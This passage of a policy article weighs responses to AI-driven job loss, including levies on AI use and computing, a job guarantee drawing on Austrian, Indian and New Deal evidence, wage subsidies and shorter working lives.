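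Korinek was an unpaid adviser to Anthropic when he and Lockwood wrote this. He now works for the company, which would have to pay a tax on computing if one were adopted. Their argument is standard economics, and Brookings disclosed the conflict of interest alongside it. Still, governments should get a second opinion on this point from people without ties to the company.

A levy on business use of AI makes more sense as a way to slow displacement than to raise money. The two aims conflict because the tax raises the most when companies keep replacing people with AI despite it. Consumption taxes and existing taxes on capital are a better way to fund a permanent programme, though a levy on AI could add a little.

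Korinek and Lockwood would change their advice if AI systems ran companies by themselves and reinvested almost everything they earned, because little human spending would be left to tax. They compare taxing such systems to harvesting a forest, where cutting too much now leaves less for later but never cutting yields nothing. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on the value of the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. Taxes on computing and robots, which they oppose for now, would become useful at that stage.

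### Public jobs instead of cash

Many Americans would prefer that the government offer work rather than a basic income. Dynan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked 12,000 people to imagine that robots could do almost any job better and more cheaply than humans. Two-thirds thought this would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. When asked how people should then get an income, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% chose a monthly payment to every adult.

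An experiment in a refugee camp supports the case for public jobs. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some refugees paid work and others only cash. Work improved their psychological well-being more than cash did, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. But people in a camp have very few other ways to fill their days, so the benefit might be smaller for Americans with more to do.

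A job guarantee offers publicly funded work to anyone who wants it. The closest thing to a trial in a rich country took place in Gramatneusiedl, an Austrian town near Vienna. From October 2020, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for a year or more. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly assigned about 60 people to start earlier or later. Those who started first had higher incomes, more structure in their days and more social contact, but no better physical health. Long-term unemployment in the town nearly disappeared. The program cost about €30,000 per person a year, close to what the authorities estimated they would otherwise have spent or lost because of that person's unemployment.

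India has tested the idea on a far larger scale. A 2005 law promised each rural household up to 100 days of paid work a year, mostly manual. The state of Andhra Pradesh later made the payments more reliable in randomly chosen areas with about 19 million people, and Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues studied the effects. Poor households' earnings rose by about 13%, mostly from private work, because employers had to compete with a better public programme. The study shows that public jobs can also help people who never take one, although village labourers have little in common with unemployed programmers.

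Card, Kluve and Weber's review was fairly positive about training, but found that public employment programmes had little or no positive effect on whether people worked afterwards. This is a serious objection to public jobs in a temporary slump, when the aim is to get people back to their old kind of work, but it matters much less if there are no private jobs to return to.

Another objection to a job guarantee is its cost. A full-time job at $15 an hour pays $31,200 a year, so ten million of them would cost $312 billion in wages alone, while giving the same people $12,000 each in cash would cost $120 billion. For the extra money, the public would get ten million people's work, if managers could find them something useful to do. A guarantee also makes it easier to decide who qualifies, because anyone who turns up for work gets paid and nobody has to prove that they lost their last job to AI.

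The United States ran a large public jobs programme in the late 1930s. The Works Progress Administration employed more than three million people at its peak, out of a labour force of about 50 million. The same proportion today would be more than ten million. But the agency mostly built roads, schools and parks, and Dynan and colleagues point out that construction now needs far more skill and machinery. They look for work that requires little training or equipment, gives people a sense of purpose, and does not displace private jobs. Caring for old people and children comes closest, because many families will need help that they can't afford.

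Even there, a guarantee would have problems. Some laid-off bookkeepers would be good carers, but others would be miserable in the job and make the people in their care miserable too. Nurseries and nursing homes have to be able to turn down applicants, whereas a guarantee has to cover nearly everyone. In its framework, Anthropic makes a narrower proposal to fund more posts where there are known shortages. That would protect standards better, but it would leave out people who can't do the work and still need an income.

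There is also a theoretical objection to tying support to work. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs on a future in which labour has lost most of its economic value. People who enjoy work will do some without extra pay, so the government should reward it only if people overlook some of its benefits. They plausibly do, since someone deciding whether to take a dull job may not foresee how much she would value having colleagues, and her family and neighbours may also benefit from her having a routine.

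Subsidies could keep more of these jobs in the private sector. Eliminating payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15%, according to Dynan and colleagues. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, goes further, raising the possibility of "large negative tax rates", under which the government would add to people's wages instead of taxing them. This would help people whose work no longer pays enough to live on, but not people whom no employer would hire at any wage.

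Another option is to share the remaining jobs by lowering the retirement age or shortening the working week. A German study that Dynan and colleagues cite found that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, while people who retired from a job did not. Retirement seems to have removed the shame of being out of work. If so, some of the harm people expect from a world with little work comes from present attitudes, which could change once joblessness was common. A government can't count on that happening quickly, so it would be wise to offer useful public jobs to those who want them and a basic level of support to those who don't.
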